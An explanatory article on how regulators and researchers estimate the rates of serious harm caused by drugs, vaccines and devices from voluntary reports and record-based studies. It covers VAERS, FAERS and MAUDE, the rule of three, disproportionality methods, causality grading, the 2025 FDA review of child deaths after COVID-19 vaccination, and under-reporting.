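# Estimating how often deployed products cause serious harm, from passive reports and retrospective studies

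## What is passive surveillance, and why are some harms unknown when a product is released?

Passive surveillance means collecting reports of harm that other people send in, without actively looking for cases. The collector is usually a regulator or public health agency, and the reports come from doctors, patients, manufacturers and hospitals who notice that something went wrong after someone used a product. Regulators have monitored drugs and vaccines this way for decades and do much the same for medical devices. More recently, governments and researchers have begun to collect reports about automated vehicles and other AI systems. These reports are often the first evidence of harms that are too rare or too slow to appear in testing.

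Reports provide a count, but people want to know the rate at which a product injures its users. Estimating that rate from the count requires several quantities that are easy to confuse. The following example, in which all numbers are invented, shows how they differ.

One million people each receive one dose of a new vaccine. Within six weeks, 50 of them develop a nerve disorder, and the regulator receives reports of 15 of these cases. Health records from earlier years suggest that about 20 people in a group of this size and age would have developed the disorder in six weeks even without the vaccine.

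| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse event | A harmful event that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it | Each of the 50 cases |
| Exposure | The amount of use in which the harm could occur | 1,000,000 doses |
| Incidence | New cases that actually occur, per unit of exposure | 5 per 100,000 doses |
| Reporting rate | Reports received, per unit of exposure | 1.5 per 100,000 doses |
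| Background rate | How often the event would occur in the same people without the product | 2 per 100,000 people in six weeks |
| Attributable risk | Extra cases that the product causes, per unit of exposure | 5 − 2 = 3 per 100,000 doses |

The vaccine therefore caused about 30 of the 50 cases. But the regulator has only the 15 reports and perhaps the number of doses. If it compares the reporting rate of 1.5 with the background rate of 2, the vaccine looks harmless, or even protective. It would also be wrong to count all 15 reports as injuries caused by the vaccine, because if people report cases it caused and cases it didn't equally often, about 6 of the 15 patients would have fallen ill anyway.

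Real databases have much the same gaps as the example. In *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System* (2025), the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which briefs members of the US Congress, noted that the public US vaccine database lacks the total number of actual cases, the number of people who received the vaccine, and the background rate, which correspond to the 50, the million and the 20. Drug reports have a similar problem. *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard*, an opinion piece in the science magazine The Scientist, points out that US data on how many people take a given drug are scattered among insurers, pharmacy benefit managers and health systems, so a count of reports has no ready denominator.

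"Serious" describes the outcome of an event, not how bad it feels. Under US law, a vaccine report is serious if it describes death, life-threatening illness, hospitalization or a longer hospital stay, permanent disability, or a birth defect, according to *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, a page by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A headache that keeps someone home from work for a day may be severe without being serious.

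### Why testing before release misses rare harms

A randomised trial avoids most of these difficulties. The researchers know how many people received the product, they record every adverse event whether or not anyone blames the product for it, and the control group provides the background rate. But trials are limited by their size. The biostatistician Morris (2025) writes in *The Complementary Components of the U.S. Vaccine Safety Monitoring System* that vaccine trials usually enrol between several hundred and tens of thousands of people per group.

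A piece of arithmetic known as the rule of three gives a quick idea of what that means. Suppose n people receive a product and none of them suffers a particular harm. If the true risk is p per person, and one person's outcome has no bearing on another's, the chance of seeing no case at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%. With any higher risk, at least one case would have turned up more than 95% of the time. So:

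(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which leaves p ≈ 3/n.

For 3,000 people the limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none has liver failure, the drug could still cause liver failure in 1 of every 1,000 users. If ten million people later take it, that upper limit amounts to 10,000 cases. The true number may be far lower, or zero, and the trial results are consistent with all of these possibilities. Only people who received the product count toward n, so if half of the 3,000 took a placebo, n is 1,500 and the limit rises to 1 in 500.

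By the same formula, if the true risk is 1 in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 treated people has about a 74% chance of including no cases. A trial would need about 30,000 treated people to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

One case proves little, because most harms also occur at some background rate without the product. Researchers need enough cases to show that the treated group had more of them than the control group, which takes a much larger trial than observing a single case. Morris calculates what a trial with 20,000 people in each group could detect, using the conventional standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the event normally affects 1 person in 1,000, the trial can detect a 2.2-fold increase. For an event that affects 1 in 10,000, the increase has to be more than 7.2-fold, and for 1 in 100,000, more than 50-fold. Detecting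 a doubling of a 1-in-10,000 event would require over 250,000 people per group. For a 1-in-100,000 event, it would require over 2.5 million per group, which is not considered feasible.

A vaccine that tripled the risk of a 1-in-10,000 disorder would probably get through a trial of 40,000 people without anyone noticing the increase. If ten million people then received it, there would be about 2,000 extra cases. That might be acceptable for a medicine that treats a deadly cancer, but it might not be for a product that healthy people take as a precaution, which is why vaccine regulators worry about even very low rates of harm.

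Trials are also limited by how long they last. Vaccine trials typically watch for expected reactions during the first week and for other events during the first month, and they follow serious events for at least six months, sometimes longer. A trial that follows people for only a year will miss a harm that first appears in the second year, however many people enrol. For a drug that people take continuously, exposure is better counted in years of use than in people. Following 3,000 patients for six months gives 1,500 patient-years, and seeing no cases of a harm in that time only rules out a risk above about 1 in 500 per year of use.

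Trials also often leave out pregnant women, frail old people and patients with several illnesses. The rule of three can't limit the risk for a group with no members in the trial, and it sets only a loose limit for a group with few. If 300 of the 3,000 participants are young men and none of them suffers a given harm, the rule limits their risk only to 1 in 100. CDC researchers quoted in Kathleen Hall Jamieson's preface to Morris's report concluded that mRNA COVID-19 vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and that the link was strongest in young males after the second dose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, vaccines and devices, added a warning to the labels in June 2021, some months after the rollout began.

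Ordinary use also differs from trial use. Trial staff follow a protocol, check doses and call patients back. Outside the trial, people combine the product with other medicines, skip check-ups, or receive the wrong dose from a clinic. The CDC hopes to detect administration errors, among other problems, from reports. The difference can be even larger for devices, because the outcome depends partly on the operator's skill.

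### How often safety warnings come after approval

Regulators add warnings to drugs after approval, as we would expect if trials miss harms. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* counts the FDA's later safety actions on the 52 new cancer drugs to which it gave accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. The agency took at least one action on 36 of them (69%). Most actions were new entries in the "warnings and precautions" part of the label, which 33 drugs received. Six drugs received a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind, and two left the market for safety reasons. Half of the 36 had their first action within 2.2 years of approval.

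That 69% does not represent medicines in general. Accelerated approval is for promising drugs against serious disease, and expedited routes often rely on fewer and shorter trials, as *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes, so we would expect more harms to come to light later. About one-third of all new medicines approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed a significant safety action, according to an analysis cited in the systematic review *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*. The review also cites an older estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal within 25 years, with half of the new boxed warnings coming in the first seven. Devices seem to follow a similar pattern. More than one-third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade had a serious recall, according to a JAMA study that RAPS, a professional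 society, summarises in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*.

These percentages show that the label at launch is provisional for at least a large minority of products. They don't measure how often products cause harm. A new warning may concern an event that affects one patient in twenty or one in fifty thousand, and widely prescribed drugs attract more scrutiny than rarely prescribed ones.

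### Who reports what, and to whom

The main channel for reports about US vaccines is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC and the FDA manage together. Anyone may submit a report, including patients and their relatives, and healthcare providers and manufacturers must report certain events. Staff accept reports even if the event is mild or unlikely to be connected with the vaccine, and most reports describe events such as fever or a sore arm. Staff look for patterns or unusually high numbers of reports, which they call signals. A signal is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the vaccine caused the event. For serious reports, staff also try to get more details from clinicians.

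The FDA receives drug reports from manufacturers, which US rules require to report, and from health professionals and consumers, who report voluntarily. Until 2026 the database was the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), and most of the research literature still uses that name. The FDA warns on its public dashboard that the data contain duplicates, that the medical details may be unconfirmed, and that the reports cannot be used to estimate incidence.

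The United Kingdom's national regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, runs a single reporting scheme, called Yellow Card, for medicines, vaccines and devices. Both professionals and the public can use it to report a suspected side effect. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency asks people to report suspected side effects even when the cause is unclear or the leaflet already lists the effect (*Reporting suspected side effects*, 2026).

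Medical devices in the US have their own database, MAUDE, which relies more on legally required reports. FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* describes the requirements. A manufacturer must report when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again, even if nobody was harmed the first time. Importers must report deaths and serious injuries to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but malfunctions only to the manufacturer. Hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities must report deaths to both, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they do not know who made the device. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

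A device report thus starts from a suspicion about the device, whereas a vaccine report requires only that the event came after the vaccination, so the two counts measure different things. The legal duty to report does not make the rate reliable either. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA still calls this a passive surveillance system. It cites under-reporting, errors, unverified causes and missing data on how often people use each device, and it advises against using the reports to compare devices or follow a trend. The number of entries can also understate the number of events, because one summary report may cover many. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study of 6,308 such reports that together contained 159,503 events.

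On May 8, 2025, the CDC and the FDA began publishing follow-up VAERS reports alongside the first report for each patient, vaccine and dose. The follow-up reports made the downloadable files larger but concern events already on file, so comparing raw row counts from before and after that date would show a false rise in harm.

The other change is that the FDA is merging seven databases, which together took in about 6 million reports a year, into the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), launched in March 2026. AEMS has replaced FAERS for drugs. It also displays VAERS data, but the VAERS website and reporting duties have not changed, according to *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* by Fiscus, chief medical officer of the Association of Immunization Managers. The FDA planned to bring in MAUDE by the end of May, but the old database evidently kept running after that.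 In late July the agency's website still described MAUDE as a separate database with monthly updates, and in August a news service published the *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026).

### Looking for cases instead of waiting for them

Active surveillance means looking for cases systematically in a defined population. In the US, researchers do this for vaccines through the Vaccine Safety Datalink, searching the electronic health records of people enrolled with participating health organisations. A retrospective study uses records of past exposures and outcomes, usually to answer one specific question.

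In the invented vaccine example, passive surveillance produced 15 reports. Suppose an agency also searches the records of 200,000 vaccinated people every week during the rollout. At an incidence of 5 per 100,000, it should find about 10 cases, whether or not a doctor reported them, and it knows the denominator. Two years later, a researcher might compare those records with the records of 200,000 similar unvaccinated people, and find 10 cases among the vaccinated and 4 among the unvaccinated. The attributable risk would then be 6 per 200,000, or 3 per 100,000. But both counts are small, and chance alone could easily change either by several cases. A count of reports from the whole country may reveal an unusual cluster sooner because it covers many more people.

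The categories overlap. The same health records can support both a weekly search and a later study, and a retrospective study of passive reports inherits all the gaps in the reporting. For estimating a rate, the important distinction is whether somebody looked for every case in a population of known size. Morris describes a US vaccine system built around this distinction, in which reports to VAERS suggest a possible harm and researchers then test the suggestion in the Datalink and other collections of health records. The CDC used both kinds of source before concluding that the vaccines caused myocarditis.

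## What can voluntary reports say about how often a harm occurs?

The number of reports a regulator receives depends on how many people used the product, how often the harm struck them, and how many of those cases somebody reported:

expected reports = exposure × (background rate in the risk window + attributable risk) × completeness

The risk window is the period after exposure in which researchers expect any case caused by the product to appear. Completeness is the share of actual cases that reach the reporting system. In the invented vaccine example above, the regulator received reports of 15 of the 50 cases, so completeness was 30%.

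The regulator has to work backwards from the 15 reports. Even if it knows the number of doses, it can't determine the background rate, the attributable risk and the completeness of reporting from one count. With the same background rate, a harmless vaccine would also produce 15 reports if completeness were 75%, as would a vaccine with an attributable risk of 13 per 100,000, more than four times the figure in the example, if completeness were 10%. To estimate a rate from the count, researchers have to get the other quantities elsewhere or assume them.

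The formula is also a simplification. It gives an average, and actual counts vary around it by chance. It is valid only if every report describes a real case, with no duplicates or wrong diagnoses. It uses the same completeness for all cases, but a doctor may be more likely to report a case that the product seems to have caused than one with an obvious alternative explanation. If so, caused and coincidental cases need separate completeness values, which makes four unknowns instead of three.

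### Comparing the reports with an expected number

An observed-versus-expected analysis takes the background rate from other records and asks whether the reports exceed it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 million people receive a vaccine, and that a certain nerve disorder normally affects 10 people per million each year. Researchers think that a case caused by the vaccine would appear within 14 days. If the vaccine has no effect, the number of cases in that window should be about

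10 million × 10 per million per year × 14/365 years ≈ 3.8

The regulator has 20 valid reports of cases within the 14 days, or 5.2 times the expected number. If the vaccine were harmless and the background rate correct, chance would produce 20 or more cases less than once in 100 million tries, so luck is not a realistic explanation. How large the risk is depends on completeness:

| Completeness | Actual cases | Cases above background | Attributable risk |
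|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 16.2 | 1.6 per million |
| 50% | 40 | 36.2 | 3.6 per million |
| 25% | 80 | 76.2 | 7.6 per million |

Chance adds some uncertainty to each row. A count of 20 is compatible with a long-run average of about 12 to 31, so if reporting were complete, the attributable risk would be between 0.8 and 2.7 per million. Uncertainty about completeness is larger and doesn't shrink as more reports come in. Researchers can estimate completeness only by comparing the reports with a fuller count of cases from another source.

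A low ratio is much weaker evidence than a high one, because under-reporting can hide an excess, as it did in the earlier vaccine example.

The ratio also depends on the length of the window. If the researchers had allowed 42 days instead of 14, the expected number of cases would have been 11.5. If no more reports had arrived after the second week, the ratio would have fallen from 5.2 to 1.7, because the same 20 cases would have been compared with four more weeks of background cases. But a window that is too short misses late cases.

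A handful of reports can be enough to act on when the event almost never happens without the product. The BMJ's *Is the US's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System broken?* (2023) notes that US regulators paused the Janssen COVID-19 vaccine in April 2021 after six reports of an unusual combination of blood clots and low platelets.

Most events are less distinctive, and the COVID-19 vaccines showed how hard the comparison can be. Regulators normally use it to examine a signal already found another way. During the pandemic, the European Medicines Agency also required manufacturers to use it to look for new signals, in reports that were monthly for at least the first year. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* (Serradell, Fretta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the results and concluded that these analyses had found no new safety concerns. The authors work for vaccine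 manufacturers, which had to carry out the analyses, so they have some reason to call them unrewarding, but the problems they describe are concrete.

For the observed count, the companies included every report that matched their search terms. They had too many reports to check each diagnosis, and they often couldn't follow up, because most reports had gone to regulators first. If a report gave no date of onset, companies might count it in every risk window. Constant news about the vaccines probably encouraged people to report, which would raise the share of cases reported by an unknown amount.

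The expected counts were no more reliable, because published background rates for the same condition varied widely between databases. One regulator asked a company that was searching for cases of a rare inflammatory syndrome to include related terms such as sepsis. The syndrome affects roughly 0.5 to 2 children per 100,000 a year after COVID-19 infection, whereas sepsis affects 300 to 600 adults per 100,000. Serradell and colleagues point out that no background rate fits such a mixture.

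Even the exposure figure may be an estimate. *Global Safety Assessment of Adverse Events of Special Interest* covers 772 million doses of Moderna's vaccine. The researchers had no worldwide count of injections, so they assumed that people had received 58% of the doses distributed. If the true share were 80%, the expected number of cases would be 38% higher and every ratio of observed to expected cases would fall by more than a quarter. The researchers call their figure conservative because assuming lower exposure reduces the expected number of cases and makes an excess easier to see.

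### Comparing one product's reports with those for other products

Disproportionality methods get around a missing denominator by leaving exposure out. They compare the share of a product's reports that name a particular event with the share for other products. In this invented case, the event is liver failure:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other events |
|---|---|---|
| The product | a = 20 | b = 80 |
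| Other products | c = 100 | d = 9,900 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides one share by the other:

[a/(a + b)] ÷ [c/(c + d)] = (20/100) ÷ (100/10,000) = 20

The reporting odds ratio uses the same four numbers but compares odds instead of shares:

(a/b) ÷ (c/d) = (20/80) ÷ (100/9,900) ≈ 25

The two measures are close whenever the event makes up a small part of the reports. If people report one in ten of the events that follow the product, whatever the event, underreporting shrinks a and b by the same factor and cancels out in both measures.

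But people don't report all events equally often. Suppose a news story prompts users of the product to send in 100 more reports, all of mild headaches. Liver failure now accounts for 20 of 200 reports, so the proportional reporting ratio drops from 20 to 10, although the risk of liver failure hasn't changed. The ratio is also the same whether the 20 reports come from ten thousand users (2,000 reports per million users) or ten million (2 per million). So a high ratio can point to a possible harm, but it does not measure incidence, and a product with a ratio of 20 is not necessarily more dangerous than one with a ratio of 5.

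Regulators therefore use the ratios to decide which reports to read more closely. The CDC's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) Standard Operating Procedures for COVID-19* (2022) define a signal as a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2, with at least three cases and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if the product and event were unrelated. A threshold of 4 gives roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm for a single comparison. The chi-squared statistic in the liver example is about 300.

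Ratios based on very few reports are unreliable. If the rest of the database suggests that a product should have 0.01 reports of some event and one report arrives, the ratio of observed to expected reports is 100. A product with 100 reports where 1 was expected has the same ratio but far better evidence. Bayesian shrinkage distinguishes the two by pulling each ratio toward a typical value, most strongly when there are few reports. In a simplified version, the analyst adds 1 to both the observed and the expected number. The single report then gives 2/1.01, or about 2, while the hundred reports give 101/2, or about 50. The FDA uses a more elaborate method of this kind for vaccines, and staff evaluate a vaccine-event pair if the lower end of the 90% interval for the shrunken ratio is above 2. This reduces false alarms from small counts, but the shrunken ratio still isn't the rate of harm among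 people who received the vaccine.

The choice of comparison products can hide a signal. Suppose 20 of vaccine A's 1,000 reports mention a heart problem (2%), compared with 20 of 10,000 for older vaccines (0.2%), a ratio of 10. Vaccine B is then introduced and causes the same problem, which 800 of its 40,000 reports mention. If the analyst adds B to the comparison group, the group's share rises to 820 of 50,000 (1.6%), and the ratio for A falls to 1.2. Specialists call this masking. *Challenges in Assessing COVID-19 Vaccines Safety Signals* warns that it could happen when one new product suddenly dominates a database.

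Masking became a political issue in the US. Johnson (2026), the Republican senator who chairs the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, alleged in a letter to the health secretary that FDA officials knew about it in March 2021 and kept their old algorithm. He said a newer algorithm had revealed about 25 signals for serious events that the old one missed, including sudden cardiac death and Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face. If he is right, the FDA had reason to investigate those events sooner, but the signals don't establish that the vaccines caused them. The CDC procedures suggest guarding against masking in the agency's own calculations by comparing COVID-19 vaccines with non-COVID vaccines from the previous five years.

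### Judging whether the product caused a particular case

Reviewers can also take reports one at a time and ask whether the product caused that patient's illness. They check whether the timing fits and look for other explanations, such as an infection or a second drug. Recurrence is especially persuasive: a rash fades when a patient stops taking a drug and comes back when she takes it again. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish drug safety organisation, combine these clues into six categories:

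| Category | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing is plausible and no other disease or drug can explain a specific, recognised event; it responds plausibly to stopping the drug and, if the test is necessary, returns on re-exposure |
| Probable or likely | The timing is reasonable and another cause is unlikely; re-exposure is not required |
| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but another disease or drug could also explain the event |
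| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional or unclassified | Reviewers need more data or are still examining it |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement or verify it |

The system works better for drugs taken daily than for vaccines. Nobody can withdraw a vaccine dose once it has been given, and a patient who has died can't receive another, so reviewers are unlikely to rate a vaccine as a "certain" cause of death.

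FDA safety staff don't normally grade how likely it is that a vaccine caused the event in an individual VAERS report. When the agency's vaccine office asked them to do so for child deaths in 2025, they described the drawbacks in a review that Johnson later attached to his letter. Experts can disagree about the same case, and no grading method has proved reliable and reproducible enough to serve as a standard. The categories also don't correspond to probabilities. The staff were particularly worried about the word "possible", because it covers cases where another explanation may be just as likely, but a lay reader may take it to mean that the product was responsible.

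Reports of deaths need particular care because some people will die soon after using any product, whether or not it is dangerous. In an invented group of one million people, of whom 1% die in an ordinary year, about 380 will die in any given two weeks. If they all received a vaccine that caused no deaths on the first day, about 380 would still die within 14 days of vaccination.

The same is true on a smaller scale for young people. The FDA staff cite estimates that sudden cardiac death kills 0.3 to 3.6 of every 100,000 people under 35 each year. In a group of 10 million, that is 1 to 14 deaths in two weeks. Many such deaths enter VAERS because the emergency authorisations for COVID-19 vaccines required vaccine providers to report every death after vaccination, whatever they thought the cause was. Suicide was one of the more common causes among the child deaths that the staff reviewed.

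By late March 2026, VAERS held 39,077 reports of deaths worldwide after COVID-19 vaccination, and 24% of those deaths had occurred within two days. Johnson argues that the raw number of reports should have been enough to raise the alarm. However, the total can't show an excess without an expected number of deaths for people of the same ages. A dangerous vaccine would produce a cluster in the first two days, but the same pattern would appear if relatives and doctors were more likely to report a death the day after an injection than one a month later. Causal claims usually need other evidence. According to CRS, expert panels look for a statistical association in whole populations and a biological mechanism that could explain it.

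### What happens when follow-up fails

Reviewers need medical records to grade a case or even confirm the diagnosis. Under the CDC procedures, a contractor requests records for every serious report. If none arrive, it keeps asking for up to three months and then closes the case, unless the patient is still in hospital. For deaths, it asks every two months for a missing autopsy report or death certificate.

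The BMJ reported in November 2023 that VAERS was not keeping up with its reports. VAERS had received nearly 60,000 reports a year before the pandemic. It received a million in 2021 and another 660,000 between then and the article. Nearly one in five met the definition of serious. The CDC office that houses VAERS had the equivalent of 70 to 80 full-time staff in November 2022, while Pfizer alone had planned for 1,800 people to handle its reports.

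The journalists spoke to more than a dozen people who had tried to file serious reports, including physicians and a state medical examiner. Some waited months for a reply and others never received one. An emergency physician who had reported six deaths received a records request for one of them. React19, an advocacy group for people with prolonged illness after COVID-19 vaccination, checked 126 of its members' reports and couldn't find about a third of them in the public database. Neither sample is representative, since people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a journalist or join an advocacy group. The findings show that follow-up failed for some serious reports, but they don't give a failure rate for VAERS as a whole.

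The agencies disputed the larger charge. An FDA spokesperson said that for every serious report, the contractor had obtained records or tried several times to get them before closing the case. The CDC said its staffing depended on the office's needs and could range from several dozen people to hundreds, including contractors and staff on loan. The FDA also said that reviewers might not contact a doctor unless they had specific questions. This could explain why some doctors heard nothing, but hardly all of them, because the procedures call for records in every serious case.

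The BMJ also found that the public database contained only first reports, while corrections and later diagnoses went into an internal one. A Los Angeles rheumatologist had reported that a 7-year-old boy was in hospital after a cardiac arrest. The boy later died, but the public entry still listed him as hospitalized. The agencies cited confidentiality, and an FDA official said the law barred them from posting anything derived from medical records. The journalists noted that the FDA's public databases for drugs and devices did include updates. The agencies partly changed their practice in May 2025, when they began publishing follow-up reports.

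Poor follow-up can make a rate estimate too high or too low, because reviewers who lack records can't remove wrong diagnoses from the count or confirm correct ones. Of the 96 child deaths in the FDA's 2025 review, staff could not assess 27.

### The claim that COVID-19 vaccines killed at least ten children

That review was the basis for the most prominent recent attempt to use voluntary reports to count deaths caused by a product. On November 28, 2025, Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine division, told staff in an email that "at least 10 children have died after and because of" COVID-19 vaccination. He called the method conservative and said the true number was higher. According to Dawn's *US Food and Drug Administration memo links 10 child deaths to Covid*, he did not give the children's ages or health conditions or name the vaccine manufacturers, and no journal had published the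 analysis.

The claim had some basis. Six days earlier, FDA safety staff had sent Prasad a table of ten children, aged 7 to 16, whose deaths they rated as probably or possibly related to vaccination. The table came to light a year later among emails quoted by Hart in *Two Girls Dropped From FDA's Death Count, and 600 Deaths "Never Investigated"*, a partisan newsletter article. But the claim presented deaths rated as possibly related to vaccination as deaths "because of" it. Prasad's own email described the ten as having "likely, probable or possible" attribution, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *FDA Chief Medical Officer Demands ‘Introspection’ by Staff*. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2025) objected to this in a letter to the FDA commissioner, calling the causal claim unsupported. Twelve former FDA commissioners and some current staff also criticised the email, according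 to KFF's *FDA Memo Linking COVID Vaccines to Child Deaths May Boost Uncertainty* (2025).

In December a health department spokesman replied that the FDA was carrying out "a thorough investigation, across multiple age groups" (HealthDay, *FDA Looks Into Reports of Deaths After COVID Vaccination*, 2025). The agency promised to release its analysis by the end of the year (BioSpace, *FDA’s own report shows no child deaths definitively caused by COVID vaccination*). It didn't, and the public first saw the staff review in May 2026, when Johnson released it.

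The review is dated December 5, 2025, a week after Prasad's email. Staff had found 96 reports of US children who died after a COVID-19 vaccination. They rated the vaccine as a certain cause of none of the deaths, a probable cause of 2, a possible cause of 5 and an unlikely cause of 62. They couldn't assess the other 27. All seven probable or possible cases followed a Pfizer vaccine and involved the heart, and reviewers had an autopsy report for each. Five of the seven involved myocarditis, which the mRNA vaccines were already known to cause.

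Hart lists four changes made in the two weeks when the list went from ten children to seven. Staff moved two girls from "possible" to "unassessable". One was an 8-year-old who had collapsed more than a month after her first dose, and whose autopsy report the contractor could not obtain. The other was a 12-year-old whose heart tissue contained traces of parvovirus B19, a common childhood infection that can cause myocarditis. A 15-year-old boy who had drowned was moved to "unlikely" after a cardiologist pointed to an inherited heart condition. The fourth child stayed on the list but went from "probable" to "possible", again because of parvovirus.

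Prasad objected that reviewers had used parvovirus to "exculpate" the vaccine in one death, although the virus is an incidental finding in many child autopsies. The review partly supports him, since the staff acknowledge that parvovirus DNA is also found in people without myocarditis. But this makes the cause of death uncertain and doesn't show that the vaccine was responsible. *Chairman Johnson Questions CDC Awarding Pfizer $1.24 Billion for mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines* (2026), from Sen. Ron Johnson's office, presents the lower count as planned by officials. However, the recorded reasons for the change are medical, and the same staff recommended a stronger warning, which would be odd if they wanted to hide the deaths. Still, the staff reached two different totals for the same deaths within two weeks, which shows how much this kind of count depends on judgement.

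Suppose each "possible" case had a 50% chance of being caused by the vaccine and each "probable" case an 80% chance. These probabilities are invented, and the staff warn that the categories can't supply real ones. We would then expect the vaccine to have caused 5 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.8, or about 4, of the seven deaths. If the cases were independent, the chance that it caused none of them would be about 1 in 800. So the review doesn't support "at least 10", but the headline that no death was definitely due to the vaccine is also a poor guide to how many it caused, because reviewers can hardly ever classify a death as definitely caused by a vaccine. The 27 unassessable deaths could raise the number by an unknown amount.

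None of these figures is a rate, and the staff say the data cannot be used to calculate one. Only one of the seven children was under 12. Manufacturers had distributed about 96 million Pfizer doses for that age group in the US, but we cannot tell from this figure how many doses children received. There is no separate distribution figure for adolescents, because they received the same product as adults.

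Studies that look for cases in a known population can set an upper limit on how often a harm occurs. In CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, the physician Jake Scott argues that the review contradicts Prasad's email. He cites a Korean surveillance study of 3.7 million adolescents who received 8.1 million Pfizer doses. The study found 184 confirmed cases of myocarditis or inflammation of the heart's outer lining, and no deaths. By the rule of three, zero deaths in 8.1 million doses puts the upper limit at about 1 death per 2.7 million doses, provided the researchers missed none. That risk is very low, but it is compatible with several deaths in a country the size of the US. Scott accepts that fatal myocarditis does occur after these vaccines, though rarely.

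Prasad left the FDA in the spring of 2026 and has not withdrawn his claim. Stieber (2026), in *FDA: 3 young women may have died from COVID-19 vaccines*, reports that he called the standard for a "certain" rating "unattainable" and said that children absolutely died from the vaccines. He has a point about the standard, but the WHO system also has a "probable" category for strong evidence that falls short of certainty, and the staff put two children in it.

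The FDA has only partly extended the exercise to adults. In December 2025 Prasad asked for a review of about 600 reported deaths among people aged 18 to 40, which he said nobody had ever investigated. But the staff say that medical officers read every report of a death after COVID-19 vaccination as it comes in, although they don't usually grade the cause. A February 2026 review of 88 deaths among younger adults rated three as possibly related to vaccination. All three were women aged 19 to 21 who fell ill about two weeks after a second dose. Stieber notes that reviewers had also identified other explanations, such as viral infection. The state of the remaining reviews was still unknown in November 2026, when Johnson demanded the records by December 11.

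The proposed warning was also delayed. The staff considered fatal myocarditis new safety information and recommended adding it to the label of every mRNA COVID-19 vaccine. A week later, according to emails that Hart quotes, the FDA's vaccine safety chief told Prasad that discussion of any label change had stalled until the adult deaths were reviewed.

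## How many serious harms go unreported?

The examples so far used an assumed value for completeness. To measure it, researchers take a fuller list of cases, such as one that staff compiled by searching hospital records for side effects, and check how many were reported.

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 studies of this kind from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, which means that a typical reporting system received about 6 of every 100 adverse drug reactions. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, so the share of reactions reported ranged from 18% down to 2%. Correcting a count of 100 reports would give about 560 reactions at the 82% rate and 5,000 at the 98% rate.

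The studies measured under-reporting by comparing reports with the reactions that researchers found through intensive data collection. Under-reporting was only somewhat lower for serious reactions, even though the researchers' searches also picked up mild ones that few doctors would think worth reporting. In 19 studies of a specific serious or severe reaction to a specific drug, the median under-reporting rate was 85%. Some of the studies in general practice also compared types of reaction, and there the median was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. But in the hospital studies that looked at serious reactions separately, the median was still 95%, which suggests that doctors don't reliably report even serious reactions.

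These medians give a small study as much weight as a large one, and they describe reporting before 2006. Hazell and Shakir called for research on whether online forms and direct reports from patients would help.

### Why people don't report

García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 later studies, mostly surveys of doctors, pharmacists and nurses. They sorted the answers using an expanded version of the "seven deadly sins" that Inman, a drug safety specialist, proposed in 1976. These were some of the common reasons:

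| Reason | Studies that found it, of 65 | Average share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: not recognising the reaction, or not knowing what to report or how | 56 | 38% |
| Lethargy: no time or interest, or putting it off | 55 | 33% |
| Complacency: believing that serious reactions are already known when a drug goes on sale | 30 | 29% |
| Diffidence: reporting only when sure that the drug was responsible | 29 | 27% |
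| Insecurity: believing that it is nearly impossible to tell whether the drug was responsible | 22 | 34% |
| No reporting form to hand | 22 | 37% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 19 | 20% |

The 86% given for ignorance in the review's abstract is the share of studies that mention it (56 of 65), not the share of professionals. Response rates to the surveys were as low as 16%, and none of the studies described the people who didn't answer. Professionals who don't fill in reporting forms may well skip surveys about reporting too, so the results could underrepresent them.

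Some of these reasons lower completeness much more for certain events than for others. A doctor who thinks that only serious reactions need reporting will leave out rashes and headaches, which doesn't affect a count of serious harms. But a doctor who reports only when sure of the cause tends to leave out the serious harms that are hardest to recognise because they look like ordinary illness. This doctor will report a patient who collapses ten minutes after an injection, but perhaps not a 70-year-old who has a heart attack three weeks into a new prescription.

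García-Abeijon and colleagues cite studies in which workshops and lectures temporarily increased reporting, so they recommend repeating the training. Researchers have studied patients much less, but patients seem to have similar reasons for not reporting. Many don't know that they can report, assume that it is the doctor's job, or simply stop taking the drug.

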